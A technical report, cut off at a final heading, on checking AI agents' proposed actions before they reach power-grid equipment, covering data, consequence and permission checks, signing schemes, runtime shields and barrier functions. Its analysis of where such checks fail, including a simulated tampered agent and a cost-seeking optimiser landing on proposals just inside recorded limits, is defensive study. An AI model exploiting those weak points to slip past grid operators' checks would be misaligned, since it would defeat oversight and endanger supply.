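# Validation layers for AI decisions in power grids and other critical infrastructure

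## How automated decisions reach equipment, and where a check can be placed

A validation layer is one or more checks, outside an AI system, that a proposed decision must pass before it takes effect. In a power grid, such a decision might raise a generator's output, open a switch on a transmission line or set a fleet of batteries charging. A bad decision can damage machinery or cut off supply to a city. Grid engineers have long checked such decisions, but the proposer, meaning whatever suggests the action, may now be a language-model agent or a controller that learned its behaviour from data, as well as an optimisation program or a person.

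Proposals for checking an AI system's decisions before they reach equipment go by names such as runtime governance and execution-time governance. No single standard sets out how to do this, and most of the proposals have been tested only in simulation or not at all. What they would add depends on how a decision travels through a grid's operational technology (the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment) and how quickly it must reach the equipment.

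### Control at four speeds

The wires of a grid store almost no energy, so generation has to match consumption from moment to moment. The frequency of the alternating current, normally 60 hertz in North America and 50 in most of the world, falls when consumption exceeds generation and rises when consumption is lower.

Protection acts fastest. A relay at the end of a transmission line measures the current and voltage there. When the readings match the pattern of a short circuit, the relay signals a circuit breaker to open. The line is usually dead within about a tenth of a second, and the control centre learns of it afterwards.

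Frequency control works over seconds. Governors on generators respond to a change in frequency almost at once, and a control-centre program called automatic generation control then signals generators every few seconds to raise or lower their output slightly. Dispatch is slower. In many electricity markets, an optimisation program runs about every five minutes, finds the cheapest set of generator outputs that meets demand without overloading any line, and sends each generator its new target. Over hours and up to a day ahead, operators switch lines in and out of service, schedule maintenance and choose which power stations will run the next day.

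These speeds determine how much time there is for a check. Tomorrow's schedule allows time for detailed studies and debate among engineers. A five-minute dispatch allows time for a computer calculation and perhaps one person's approval. Relays act too quickly for any check at the time, so engineers have to do the checking months beforehand, when they choose the relay's settings.

### Measurements, the state estimate and the N-1 rule

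A control centre collects readings of voltage, power flow and switch position from substations every few seconds. Some arrive late, some are missing and all contain error. The control centre therefore works from a state estimate, its best calculation of voltages and flows across the grid. In the standard method a program looks for the state x that makes the following sum as small as possible:

J(x) = Σ (zᵢ − hᵢ(x))² / σᵢ²

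Here x stands for the voltages at every point of the grid, zᵢ is the reading from meter i, hᵢ(x) is the reading expected from that meter if the voltages were x, and σᵢ is the meter's typical error. The fit therefore gives more weight to accurate meters. A reading far from its fitted value stands out as suspect if other meters cover the same part of the grid.

The functions hᵢ come from the network model, the operator's digital record of lines, ratings, connections and settings. If that record shows an open switch as closed, the estimate and every later calculation that relies on the record can be wrong, even if every meter works.

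Operators also plan for failures under the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to stay within limits after the loss of any single major element, such as a line, a transformer or a generator. A program starts from the state estimate, simulates the loss of each element in turn and lists whatever would overload. Operators therefore often reduce the flow on a line that is well below its rating, because it would overload if a neighbouring line failed.

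### What AI does in grids in late 2026

Relays, automatic generation control and dispatch programs already act without a person in between. Engineers can inspect the written rules or equations these systems follow more easily than they can inspect a learned model. For AI, it matters whether a system forecasts and advises, acts once somebody approves, or acts alone. According to operators' own documents, nearly all present use of AI is for forecasting and advice.

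The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) manages about 90% of the state's electric load. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) lists two forecasting tools in use. One predicts how much energy the state's batteries will hold, and the other predicts the demand of large flexible loads, which are large customers that can vary their consumption. Each forecasts the next two hours in five-minute steps, and the next day and week in hourly steps. The forecast is the average of seven learned models, with a separate neural network for some extreme weather. A bad forecast can lead to a bad dispatch only through the people and programs that use it.

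In the same document, ERCOT envisages language models reading grid measurements, suggesting adjustments and recommending emergency actions such as load shedding, in which an operator deliberately disconnects some customers to keep power on for the rest. It also lists reasons for caution, including scarce training data on power systems, poor adaptation to physical principles and a lack of safety guardrails. The document dates from August 2025, and language models have improved a great deal since, so newer ones might well handle physics better. The concern about guardrails is less outdated, because a better model does not come with an external check.

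Great Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO) is at a similar stage. *AI First design discovery and prototyping*, the closing report of a NESO innovation project, describes Volta, a prototype meant to augment control-room operations and support decisions. In June 2026, a UK government interim note still described Volta as work under way. The terms of reference for the government's *Review of AI deployment in the electricity networks* (2025) had called autonomous grids a "prospect". The finished review, Lucy Yu's *AI deployment in electricity networks*, came out on 8 September 2026, and one of its four areas of recommendation is clear governance for increasing autonomy. British policymakers evidently expect more autonomy than the control room has now.

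Research bodies describe much the same boundary, though it is shifting somewhat. EPRI, the Electric Power Research Institute, reports that utilities are moving from AI demonstrations to using AI in planning, field work, outage restoration and "emerging agentic workflows". *A Roadmap Towards Agentic Intelligence in Power Systems* (Zhang and Xie, 2025), presented at an ERCOT meeting in December 2025, describes agents that operate standard grid-simulation programs to assist engineers, who guide them and stay in control. These agents act within simulation studies and do not operate substation equipment.

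Public evidence of AI acting directly on grid equipment is thin. ERCOT's inventory of machine learning in use contains no system that sends commands to equipment, and NESO presents Volta as decision support, so neither operator documents direct AI control of a transmission grid. Two operators do not represent the whole industry, and power stations and markets may well be further along. Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026) reports that generating companies use AI in plant operations and to bid power into markets. Frontier Economics (2026), a consultancy, describes energy applications ranging from document summaries to systems that execute actions in markets and operational systems. Market analysts at Verdantix judge that adoption of AI for real-time autonomous control is limited because of security, regulation and operational risk. Learned agents can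 run a whole grid unaided in simulation.

### One decision and five places to check it

Suppose two parallel lines carry power from west to east, with 380 megawatts (MW) on the northern line and 200 MW on the southern one. If the southern line failed, 40% of its flow would shift onto the northern line, which would then carry 380 + 0.4 × 200 = 460 MW. That is 25 MW above the northern line's post-outage limit of 435 MW, so the grid breaks the N-1 rule even though it is working normally.

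A proposer suggests moving 60 MW of generation from a power station in the west to one in the east. The flow on any given line changes by only part of that amount. If each megawatt moved lowers the northern line's flow after the outage by half a megawatt, the move lowers that flow by 30 MW, to 430 MW, and the grid complies with 5 MW to spare.

A check can go in five places between the suggestion and the turbines. The times below are order-of-magnitude figures for a decision inside a five-minute dispatch cycle.

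| Place of the check | Time available | Failure it targets |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Seconds to about a minute | Stale, missing or false measurements; wrong switch positions |
| Predicted consequence | Seconds to a minute or two | An action that would break a limit, now or after an outage |
| Permission | Milliseconds for a written rule, minutes for a person | An action beyond the proposer's authority, or one whose approval has lapsed |
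| Equipment | Milliseconds for protection, seconds for a plant's own controller | A command or condition that the machinery cannot withstand |
| Fleet or whole system | Seconds to hours, continuing after the action | Actions that are safe singly and harmful together |

The first place for a check is the input data. If the meter on the southern line froze at 200 MW an hour ago and the true flow is now 260, losing that line would put 484 MW on the northern one. The 60 MW move would bring this down to 454, still 19 MW too high, while every screen in the control centre showed the problem as solved. A data check can compare the age of each reading with a limit, and the flow at one end of a line with the flow at the other. Bad input is a common fault in practice. When ERCOT analysed anomalous prices in its real-time market, it found that most came from erroneous input to the dispatch program. Its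 rule-based detection was slow and error-prone, and some problems could go unnoticed for more than six months. ERCOT is developing a replacement that combines statistical tests for outliers with learned models, and reports faster diagnosis in early results. These were pricing faults found after the event, so they show that a mature control centre can run on wrong data for months, but not how often bad data endangers equipment.

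Once the data is known to be sound, a consequence check calculates the state of the grid after the proposed action and compares it with operating limits. For the 60 MW move, it would confirm the 430 MW on the northern line. It might also find that the extra generation in the east overloads a transformer next to the power station, which a proposer focused on one line could easily miss. The check can let a harmful action through (an unsafe approval) or block a safe one (a false rejection). Time limits how much it can cover. ERCOT says its optimisation of power flows under outage constraints is so slow that staff have to narrow the scope of real-time studies, and suggests that machine learning could speed it up and allow broader studies. That may be right, but a learned approximation inside the check would itself need checking, since its errors could coincide with the proposer's.

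An action that is physically safe may still need permission. An operator might let an AI agent move up to 50 MW by itself but require a person's approval above that, so a 60 MW move would have to wait even if its calculations are sound. Approval can also become outdated. If an engineer approves an action at 10:00 and a transmission line trips at 10:10, the approval was for a grid state that no longer exists. A check on permission therefore needs to tie each approval to a specific action, time and state estimate.

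Suppose that when the command reaches the power stations, the eastern generator is running at 250 MW and can produce at most 300 MW. Its controller stops at 300 MW, so output rises by 50 MW in the east but falls by 60 MW in the west. Automatic generation control makes up the missing 10 MW from somewhere else, perhaps from a generator that pushes power back onto the northern line. The local limit has changed the decision into one that nobody assessed, rather than refusing it. Behind the controller, protection systems guard equipment regardless of who issued the command or why. But they work from local measurements, and tripping an overloaded line to save it moves its flow onto neighbouring lines, which can put the wider supply at risk.

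The last place for a check is above the individual decisions, where it can take account of how they interact. A second program, designed to minimise cost, could find a cheap western power station running below capacity and move the 60 MW back. Five minutes later, the original proposer could move it east again. Each move could pass a check that covers only that move's target, while the generators swing back and forth and the overload keeps returning. A report on automation in energy networks by Energy Systems Catapult, a British innovation centre, warned that algorithms with conflicting objectives could set off oscillations, and that an error in one could start a feedback loop that ends in widespread failure. The report drew on interviews and desk research, so it identifies a plausible hazard but does not measure how often it occurs. Even small moves can cause problems, since 60 MW is only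 about 0.04% of the generating capacity that ERCOT manages, far too little to upset the overall balance, but can determine whether one line is overloaded.

### Proposals for checking decisions at the moment of execution

Widely used frameworks for managing AI describe what an organisation should govern and monitor, but leave open where to place such checks. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) criticises a group of frameworks for this, including the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems. They do not specify where software should test an approval threshold, how it should block an unsafe action, or which records are needed to replay a disputed action.

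Two proposals for AI agents in general are meant to fill this gap. *Policy Cards* (2025) would put an agent's rules into a machine-readable file that links each rule to measurable evidence, so that compliance depends less on auditors interpreting prose. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) combines executable policies with escalation to a human and widens an agent's authority step by step. In the 60 MW case, both would mainly help control whether the agent is permitted to act. A rule such as the 50 MW threshold is easy to write in a form that a computer can enforce, but someone who knows the grid still has to choose the number.

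*A Framework for Execution-Time AI Governance* proposes a check at the "execution-finality boundary", the last technical step before an effect becomes irreversible, such as a database commit or the transmission of a command. One contributor posted the proposal on Futurium, a European Commission discussion platform, and it does not represent Commission policy. Its premise is that an AI system may compute an output without having the authority to put it into effect. At the boundary, a separate component verifies that the running model is an approved one and that purpose, time, place and sensor readings satisfy the stated conditions. If both checks pass, the component releases a cryptographic key or signature, without which the output cannot take effect, whatever the application does.

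In the example, the power stations would accept only signed instructions, and the AI system would not hold the signing key. A programming error or a compromised application could not skip the check, as it could with a rule engine whose result the application can ignore. The check would also catch a stale approval if the conditions included an expiry time.

The post compares the scheme to HTTPS, the protocol that secures web connections, and claims that cryptographic enforcement makes trust in the AI unnecessary. But HTTPS confirms which server a browser has reached and keeps the traffic private, without showing whether the shop at the other end is honest. A signature on the 60 MW instruction would likewise prove that the required tests took place, but not that the southern line's meter was working or that the network model was up to date. The scheme shifts trust to the people who write the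 conditions and the instruments that supply the data.

Blocking an action also has different consequences on a grid than in a browser. The proposal's controls fail closed, meaning they block an action when in doubt. A dropped browser connection loses the user a web page, whereas blocking the 60 MW move leaves the northern line one failure away from overload. If the signing service breaks down, no corrective instruction can get through. The check therefore needs a fallback, a simpler and trusted control that takes over when the layer refuses an action or the AI system fails. The post gives no grid example and reports no test.

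*Computation Is Not Authority*, a September 2026 Internet-Draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, describes a similar design based in hardware. An AI system's proposed operation remains a "Candidate Act" with no effect until it passes protected validation and a second, independent verification at the point of execution. Internet-Drafts are working documents that last six months at most, and this one expires on 13 March 2027. Its wording is so close to that of the Futurium post that the two hardly count as independent support for the idea.

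The proposal aimed most directly at electricity is the Adaptive AI Governance Framework for the Electric Sector (AAIGF-E), which Suhail Ahmad Rana, an independent researcher, posted as a preprint on SSRN in April 2026. Rana's *AI governance and OT security for critical infrastructure* describes the framework as having 111 controls in 11 risk domains. His *Research led AI governance for critical infrastructure* lists its seven phases as Govern, Design, Implement, Assure, Monitor, Respond and Recover, and its targets as AI used for load forecasting, contingency assessment, decision support and the coordination of small energy sources. The framework maps its controls to existing schemes, chiefly the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) rules of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets mandatory reliability standards and has also published a white paper on AI.

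Rana presents AAIGF-E as an overlay on the CIP rules, not a replacement, and argues that no mandatory standard now covers the integrity of AI models, their drift away from training conditions, or the influence of their output on operators. That influence matters because an AI system that only advises can still steer the grid through an operator who has stopped questioning it, and a check on commands alone would come too late to detect this. AAIGF-E is a catalogue of controls that an organisation audits itself against. It can require a validation layer, model monitoring and a recovery plan, but it does not itself check proposed actions before they reach a generator. It also has no track record. Rana's account lists papers, talks and mappings to other frameworks, and offers utilities pilot assessments, but reports no results from any.

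*Lifecycle-Integrated Security for AI-Cloud Convergence in Cyber-Physical Infrastructure* (2026) includes a transmission operator and a runtime governance layer. It uses a constructed scenario to illustrate its defences against deliberate tampering.

Utilities and laboratories have meanwhile begun to assess AI systems before deployment. Idaho National Laboratory's *Cognito Workbook 2026* (2026) has a utility classify a proposed use as ready now, emerging or future, and later choose engineering and operational safeguards according to the consequences of failure. This order also suits the 60 MW decision, since a tool that forecasts the flow on the northern line needs different checks from an agent that changes it. In August 2026 EPRI (2026) launched SAFERai.power, an initiative with more than 25 founding members, including utilities, technology companies, regulators and market operators. It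 plans a common framework of failure modes, autonomy levels, guardrails and tiers of use, along with evidence templates and an open-source assessment tool. Because these were announced as future deliverables, utilities cannot yet use results from them to decide about direct control.

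## Testing a proposed action against a model of the grid

A consequence check resembles the calculations that control rooms already run under the N-1 rule. Proposals for AI systems would run such a check on every command before releasing it. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) describes one for language-model agents step by step.

### From command to verdict

The check begins by limiting what the proposer can ask for. TwinGridShield accepts only typed commands, which have a fixed form and fixed fields. An agent can change a generator's output, open a line, shed a stated fraction of the load at one location, or do nothing. This stage rejects free-text instructions and requests to open a line that does not exist, but it accepts a request to open the wrong line because all the fields are valid. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), a tutorial, recommends that the language model plan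 and explain but leave every calculation of a physical quantity to a trusted solver.

The program then copies the current state estimate, applies the command to the copy, calculates the state that would follow and compares it with the limits. The release rule is:

G(x, a) = 1 if a is a valid command and f̂(x, a) is in S; otherwise G(x, a) = 0

Here x is the present state of the grid, a is the proposed action and f̂(x, a) is the model's prediction of the state after the action. S is the set of safe states, those that satisfy the limits. In TwinGridShield, a state in S must keep the grid in one connected piece, and the power-flow equations must have a solution. No line may carry more than its rating, each generator must stay between its minimum and maximum output, and load shedding must stay below a cap, both in total and for critical customers.

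If G = 1, the command goes to the equipment. If G = 0, the equipment does nothing, and the program sends a human operator or a separately certified controller a list of the limits the command would break. This list helps an operator look for a remedy, which a refusal alone would not do. For example, it might show that line 1-3 would carry 150 MW against a rating of 120 MW. The tutorial also recommends that a system stop and report why a check failed, and warns against silently repairing a value.

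Rafy proves that no released command can take the grid outside S, given three assumptions: every command passes through the check, the equipment obeys only released commands, and the model predicts the quantities that S limits without error. Engineers can meet the first two by giving the agent no credentials for the equipment. No grid model fully meets the third, so how useful the proof is depends on how large the model's errors are.

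### The DC power-flow equations

TwinGridShield predicts the new state with DC power flow, a simplified model that many grid studies use because a computer can solve it very quickly. Despite the name, it describes an alternating-current grid. It treats the grid as a set of buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect, and it has two equations:

p = Aᵀ B A θ

f = B A θ

The list θ holds the voltage angle at each bus. Voltages across a grid rise and fall at the same frequency but slightly out of step, and the angle measures how far each bus is ahead or behind. Power flows from buses that are ahead to buses that are behind. The matrix A has one row per line, with 1 at the line's starting bus, −1 at its end bus and 0 elsewhere, so Aθ lists the angle difference across every line.

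B is a diagonal matrix of the lines' susceptances. In this model, a line's susceptance is 1 divided by its reactance, or opposition to alternating current. Multiplying the angle differences by B gives f, the flow on each line. Multiplying f by the transposed matrix Aᵀ gives the net flow out of each bus, which must equal p, the generation minus the consumption at that bus. Given p, the program solves the first equation for θ and uses the result in the second to calculate the flows. It sets the angle at one bus to zero, and one generator, called the slack, makes up any difference between total supply and demand.

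### A three-bus example

Suppose three buses form a triangle of lines with equal reactances, and each line has a recorded rating of 120 MW. A power station at bus 1 generates 150 MW, and customers at bus 3 use all of it. Let each line carry 1,000 MW per radian of angle difference, and let the angle at bus 3 be zero. The first equation then gives:

Bus 1: 1,000 × (θ₁ − θ₂) + 1,000 × θ₁ = 150

Bus 2: 1,000 × (θ₂ − θ₁) + 1,000 × θ₂ = 0

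The solution is θ₁ = 0.10 and θ₂ = 0.05. Line 1-3 carries 100 MW, and the other 50 MW flows through bus 2. The direct route carries twice as much power because it has half the reactance of the path through bus 2.

A maintenance crew now needs line 1-2 out of service, and an agent proposes to open it. This would remove the path through bus 2, so all 150 MW would flow on line 1-3, and the check rejects the proposal. The agent then proposes to move 60 MW of generation from bus 1 to bus 2. After that move, opening line 1-2 would leave 90 MW on line 1-3 and 60 MW on line 2-3, so the check allows it.

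| State of the grid | Line 1-2 | Line 1-3 | Line 2-3 | Result against 120 MW ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 MW at bus 1, all lines closed | 50 MW | 100 MW | 50 MW | Within limits |
| 150 MW at bus 1, line 1-2 open | – | 150 MW | 0 MW | Refuse |
| 90 MW at bus 1 and 60 MW at bus 2, all lines closed | 10 MW | 80 MW | 70 MW | Within limits |
| 90 MW at bus 1 and 60 MW at bus 2, line 1-2 open | – | 90 MW | 60 MW | Release |

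But suppose the record for line 1-3 is wrong, and its true rating is 80 MW. With all lines closed and the generation moved, the line is exactly at its true limit. Opening line 1-2 raises the flow on line 1-3 to 90 MW, an overload of 12.5%, but the check approves the action because 90 MW is below the recorded rating of 120 MW. The calculation contains no mistake, and running it again on the same record would produce the same approval.

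### What AC power flow and N-1 analysis add

The full AC equations, as Zhang, Saber and colleagues (2025), in *Grid-Agent*, write them for each bus i, are:

Pᵢ = Vᵢ Σⱼ Vⱼ [Gᵢⱼ cos(δᵢ − δⱼ) + Bᵢⱼ sin(δᵢ − δⱼ)]

Qᵢ = Vᵢ Σⱼ Vⱼ [Gᵢⱼ sin(δᵢ − δⱼ) − Bᵢⱼ cos(δᵢ − δⱼ)]

Pᵢ and Qᵢ are the net active and reactive power entering the grid at bus i. Active power does useful work. Reactive power moves back and forth between equipment in every cycle and delivers no net energy, but it takes up line capacity and strongly affects voltage. Vᵢ is the voltage magnitude at bus i, δᵢ is the voltage angle (θ in the DC equations), and Gᵢⱼ and Bᵢⱼ describe the electrical connection between buses i and j. The sums run over all buses j.

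The DC model omits the second equation and simplifies the first by assuming that every voltage equals its nominal value, the lines have no resistance and the angle differences are small. *Error Accumulation using Linearized Models for Aggregating Flexibility in Distribution Systems* (2025) describes the model as accurate for high-voltage transmission but less suitable for low-voltage distribution, where resistance is higher relative to reactance. According to earlier work cited in *Lossy DC Power Flow* (2016), errors become significant once a line's resistance reaches a quarter of its reactance.

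Even on a transmission grid, a DC check can understate a line's load. In *The Risk of Cascading Failures in Electrical Grids Triggered by Extreme Weather* (2021), various lines carried more in the AC model than in the DC model because of reactive power. If line 1-3 carried 45 megavars of reactive power along with its 90 MW, its total load would be √(90² + 45²), or about 101 megavolt-amperes. The extra 11 would use up more than a third of the 30 MW of spare capacity that the DC check found. The DC model also leaves out losses, so a schedule that balances supply and demand in the model generates slightly too little power for the real grid. According to *Solutions of DC OPF are Never AC Feasible* (2019), cost-minimising schedules from DC optimal power flow (OPF) never satisfy the AC model.

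Voltage is the more serious omission, because the DC model assumes that it is normal everywhere. In *GridAnchor*, Bahi and Masrur (2026) simulated a rural distribution network in which a small language model set battery charging and reduced renewable output when necessary. In the worst incident, a unit or scale error in one of the model's messages raised the voltage at seven buses above the limit of 1.05 times nominal, to a peak of 1.067. Every measurement was correct and no agent reported a problem. A DC check could not have detected the overvoltage, because it does not calculate voltage.

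The 14-bus test grid that Rafy used has 20 lines and five generators, so a full N-1 analysis would need 25 further power-flow calculations for every proposal. This is easy on a small grid but gets harder as grids grow, particularly with AC equations. Faster approximations could help. *Voltage-sensitive distribution factors for contingency analysis and topology optimization* (2025) tested one by simulating the loss of each line on three standard grids, and found far smaller errors than with the DC model.

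In the three-bus grid, opening line 1-2 after the 60 MW move leaves both remaining lines within their ratings. But if line 1-3 then failed, bus 1 would lose its only connection and customers at bus 3 would immediately lose 90 of their 150 MW, so the opening would fail an N-1 check.

It would also refuse the earlier 60 MW move. At the start, losing any one of the three lines would overload another. The move prevents the overload if line 1-2 fails, but losing either of the other two lines would still put 150 MW on a single line. Because the release rule allows an action only if the resulting state is fully safe, it rejects partial improvements. A usable check needs a further rule for a grid that is already outside its limits, such as releasing any action that reduces existing violations and creates no new ones. TwinGridShield's published rule has no such provision.

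### What the TwinGridShield trials measured

Rafy tested the check in 1,000 simulated trials with randomly varied demand. A program that chose actions at random replaced the language model. In 500 of the trials, it imitated an agent that had been deliberately tampered with, and it proposed 421 unsafe actions. A check on only the command's form let all 421 through. TwinGridShield released none of them, and it blocked no safe action in any of the 1,000 trials. The median check took 0.18 milliseconds.

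The score of zero is weaker evidence than it seems. The experiment decided which proposals were unsafe using the same DC model, grid state, line ratings and limits as the check, so only a programming error could have produced an unsafe approval. The score would still have been zero if every rating in the model had been wrong. Rafy makes the same point and presents the result as confirmation that the code follows its rule. The paper's 95% confidence interval of 0 to 0.76% estimates how often the code might break that rule in similar trials, but not how often the rule would fail on a real grid.

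A second, more informative experiment tested each action on a grid with different loads or lower line ratings, while the check still used its original data. Of the actions that were unsafe on this changed grid, the table gives the share that the check accepted.

| Error in the check's data | 5% error | 10% error | 20% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load at each bus higher or lower than measured, by up to the stated error | 1.94% | 4.02% | 5.63% |
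| Every line's true rating below the recorded one by the stated error | 10.24% | 16.85% | 30.09% |

Load errors partly cancel, because some buses use more power than the check assumes and others use less. The rating errors in this test all overstate a line's limit, so each one makes the check more lenient. The check wrongly approves actions that leave a line's flow above its true limit but below its recorded one. On the three-bus grid, a true rating 20% below the record would be 96 MW, so the 90 MW approval would still be right but an approval at 100 MW would be wrong.

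The check blocked no safe actions in this experiment either. For the rating errors, this follows from the design, because true ratings were never higher than recorded ones, so any flow above the recorded rating was also above the true one. If some true ratings were higher, the check could reject safe actions. The test also excluded cases in which the altered grid was already unsafe before the action, when an operator would most need a good decision. This removed 159 of 1,000 trials at the 20% rating error.

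The percentages would not apply directly to a real control room. Rafy assigned the line ratings for the experiment, tested one action on one snapshot in each trial, and used no language model. The proportion of wrong approvals also depends on how many proposals come close to a limit, because an action that cuts off a whole substation is obviously unsafe even when the ratings are somewhat wrong.

An AI agent could easily produce more borderline proposals than a random program. Moving generation usually costs money, so an agent looking for the cheapest way to open line 1-2 would move 30 MW instead of 60, which leaves exactly 120 MW on line 1-3 and passes the check. The better an optimiser is at finding cheap approved actions, the more of them will be right at the recorded limit, where a small error in the record makes the approval unsafe.

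### The cost of a safety margin

The obvious remedy is to check actions against a stricter limit than the official one. This margin prevents some unsafe approvals, but it also makes the validation layer reject or change more actions that were already safe.

Bahi and Masrur measured this trade-off in their simulated distribution network. Their system, GridAnchor, tests the agents' messages against measurements and a simplified grid model. It can replace a suspect action with the closest one that keeps every voltage inside the limits by a margin. Over 16 simulated days, it left no voltage outside the limits and cut renewable generation by 32.7 megawatt-hours (MWh). A reference controller given the true state of the grid cut 30.0 MWh. A simpler filter that adjusted every action also prevented all violations, but it cut 50.0 MWh.

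Without the margin, violations came back, at 0.0141% of all the voltages in the simulation, compared with 0.0700% when the agents ran with no protection. A margin calculated from clean data covered only a third of the errors that arose when the system repaired actions. The margin that worked was almost four times as large, mainly because the estimated voltages were less accurate in those conditions. An operator who sets a margin from tests on clean data will probably set it too low.

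In the trials, a plain AC power-flow check with the same repair step as GridAnchor left only 0.0002% of voltages outside the limits, and 16 days were too few to distinguish the two statistically. These results do not show that a check needs a learned detector as elaborate as GridAnchor's.

### Testing a whole plan or a single step

Rafy lists four earlier language-model systems for grids that execute actions, and finds no explicit check of physical consequences in three of them. The fourth, Grid-Agent, tests a whole plan of several actions on a copy of the grid. A language model proposes the plan, which can include opening or closing switches, using batteries or disconnecting some customers. A second component applies each action to the copy after checking that the power-flow calculation will not fail. A validator then checks for overloaded lines, voltages outside the limits and disconnected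 buses. If the plan does not improve the condition of the copy, the system restores the copy to its earlier state and asks for a new plan.

Zhang and colleagues call this restoration a rollback, but it applies only to the simulation. Closing a switch again on a real grid does not give customers back the supply they lost while it was open, and other equipment may have tripped by then. Testing a plan on the copy is safe, even if the plan is bad, as long as nothing reaches the real grid until the whole plan has passed.

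In tests on networks of up to 69 buses, four of the six language models resolved every scenario, while the two smallest resolved 63% and 44%. The fastest model averaged less than six seconds and the larger ones more than 16, times that would fit within a five-minute dispatch cycle. All six models date from 2025, so current ones may well do better. The tests measured how often the planner found a solution, but not how often the validator approved a harmful one. Some solutions involved placing a new battery at a chosen bus, which no control room can do in an emergency.

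*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) tests one action at a time. A controller trained by trial and error in simulation proposes each action. A runtime shield, a program that checks each action just before it takes effect, simulates the grid one step ahead and vetoes the action if any line would exceed a loading threshold. Loading is the flow on a line divided by its rating, so a line at 1.00 is at its rating. In the appendix, the threshold is 0.98 and the shield replaces a vetoed action with doing nothing, but the main text describes a search for the closest safe alternative.

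Malik ran the controller with and without the shield, and built a two-level version in which the learned part chooses only from a short list of switching actions. Each run could last up to 200 steps. The first test used a 14-bus grid, and a line failed during the run. The second test used a much larger grid that the controllers had not trained on.

| Test | Controller | Average steps survived | Average peak loading | Average vetoes |
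|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line failure, 14-bus grid | Learned controller alone | 50.35 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Line failure, 14-bus grid | Learned controller with shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Line failure, 14-bus grid | Two-level controller with shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Large grid | Learned controller alone | 200 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Large grid | Shield with a simple proposer | 200 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
| Large grid | Two-level controller alone | 200 | 0.98 | 0 |
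| Large grid | Two-level controller with shield | 200 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

After a line failure, the shield tripled the time that the learned controller kept the grid running, but the most heavily loaded line still peaked at 14% above its rating. Vetoing actions can prevent new overloads but cannot remove one that the failure has already caused. If the best available action would still leave a line above the threshold, the shield blocks it and does nothing. The two-level controller did much better in the same test, though the shield intervened only about once in four runs. The proposer was probably responsible for most of the improvement, but Malik did not run the two-level controller without the shield in this test, so the shield's contribution is unknown.

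The results on the large grid do not support Malik's conclusion that a plain learned controller is insufficient. All four versions lasted the full 200 steps, and the plain controller's peak loading of 0.88 was almost the same as the complete system's 0.87. The shield did help the two-level controller, lowering its peak loading from 0.98 to 0.87. But the paper is weak evidence for any ranking of the four designs, because its averages come from a small number of runs with no indication of how much they varied, and the manuscript still contains a note to replace its figures.

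### Control barrier functions

Malik labels some versions of the shield "CBF", for control barrier function, but gives no such function. A genuine control barrier function acts continuously and limits how fast the grid may approach a limit, which a one-step veto does not do. It is a quantity h that is positive when the grid is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. Albustami, Taha and Johnson (2026), in *Power System CBFs*, use these two:

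Frequency: h = Δω²ₘₐₓ − (ω − ω₀)²

Voltage: h = (v − vₘᵢₙ)(vₘₐₓ − v)

In the first, ω is the frequency at a generator, ω₀ is the normal frequency and Δωₘₐₓ is the largest deviation allowed. In the second, v is the voltage at a bus, with its lower and upper limits. In the simplest form of the method, every command must satisfy:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

The left side is the rate at which h changes, and α is a positive number that the engineer chooses. Suppose the frequency is allowed to deviate from normal by up to 0.5 hertz and α is 1 per second. At 0.2 hertz below normal, the frequency is allowed to fall by up to about 0.53 hertz per second. At 0.4 hertz below, it is allowed to fall by only about 0.11 hertz per second, and at the limit it is not allowed to fall at all. A grid that starts inside the limits therefore stays inside them, a property engineers call forward invariance.

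A filter built on this condition adjusts commands instead of accepting or refusing them. At each moment, it changes the existing controller's proposed command only as much as needed to satisfy the condition. In a simulation of a four-generator grid with rapidly rising demand, the filter of Albustami and colleagues kept the lowest voltage above its limit by about 2.2% of nominal, compared with about 0.7% without the filter.

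The guarantee needs a detailed model of how the grid changes over time, including the controls on each generator. A command changes the frequency only after passing through a governor and a turbine, so the condition involves several rates of change instead of one. If the equipment is not powerful enough to meet the condition, the guarantee lapses, and the filter permits a violation but is designed to keep it small. The guarantee covers smooth changes between sudden events such as a switch opening. The method could supervise voltage only at buses with a generator. In a larger test with ten generators, two of the generator buses began outside the voltage limits, so the researchers left them out.

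Few AI systems have protection of this kind. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz et al., 2026) surveys AI agents in power systems, vehicles and robots, high-performance computing, and communication networks. It reports limited use of runtime monitoring and formal verification (mathematical proof that a system stays within its limits) in all four fields.

### What a steady-state check cannot detect

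DC and AC power flow both describe a grid that has settled after a change. They leave out the seconds in between, when generators speed up or slow down and can fall out of step. If a power station fails, the calculation assigns the missing power to the slack generator. On the real grid, the frequency falls until other generators respond, and it may cross a limit before it recovers. In *Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters*, Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese (2026) address this with filters on inverters, the devices that connect solar panels and batteries to the grid. Each filter uses only local estimates of the frequency and its rate of change, so it needs no instruction from a control centre. They tested the filters on a detailed simulation of a 39-bus grid and derived estimates of how far the frequency could still go beyond its limits.

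A more thorough consequence check could run a dynamic simulation of every proposal. This takes longer than a power-flow calculation and, as Albustami and colleagues point out, covers only the starting conditions and disturbances someone chose to simulate.

Generators, transformers and capacitor banks adjust automatically to hold the voltage steady, some within a second and others over minutes. An AC calculation can include the settings they eventually reach if the network model describes their controls correctly. It does not show whether the voltage drops too far before the slower devices respond, or whether several of them start to work against each other.

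Protection settings can also cause an approved action to cut off customers. Suppose line 1-3 really can carry 120 MW, but its relay trips at the current corresponding to 85 MW, perhaps because engineers chose the setting when the grid was different. The check approves opening line 1-2 because the predicted flow on line 1-3 is only 90 MW. The relay then disconnects line 1-3, and customers at bus 3 lose 90 of their 150 MW even though no line exceeded its rating.

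## Giving the check its own evidence

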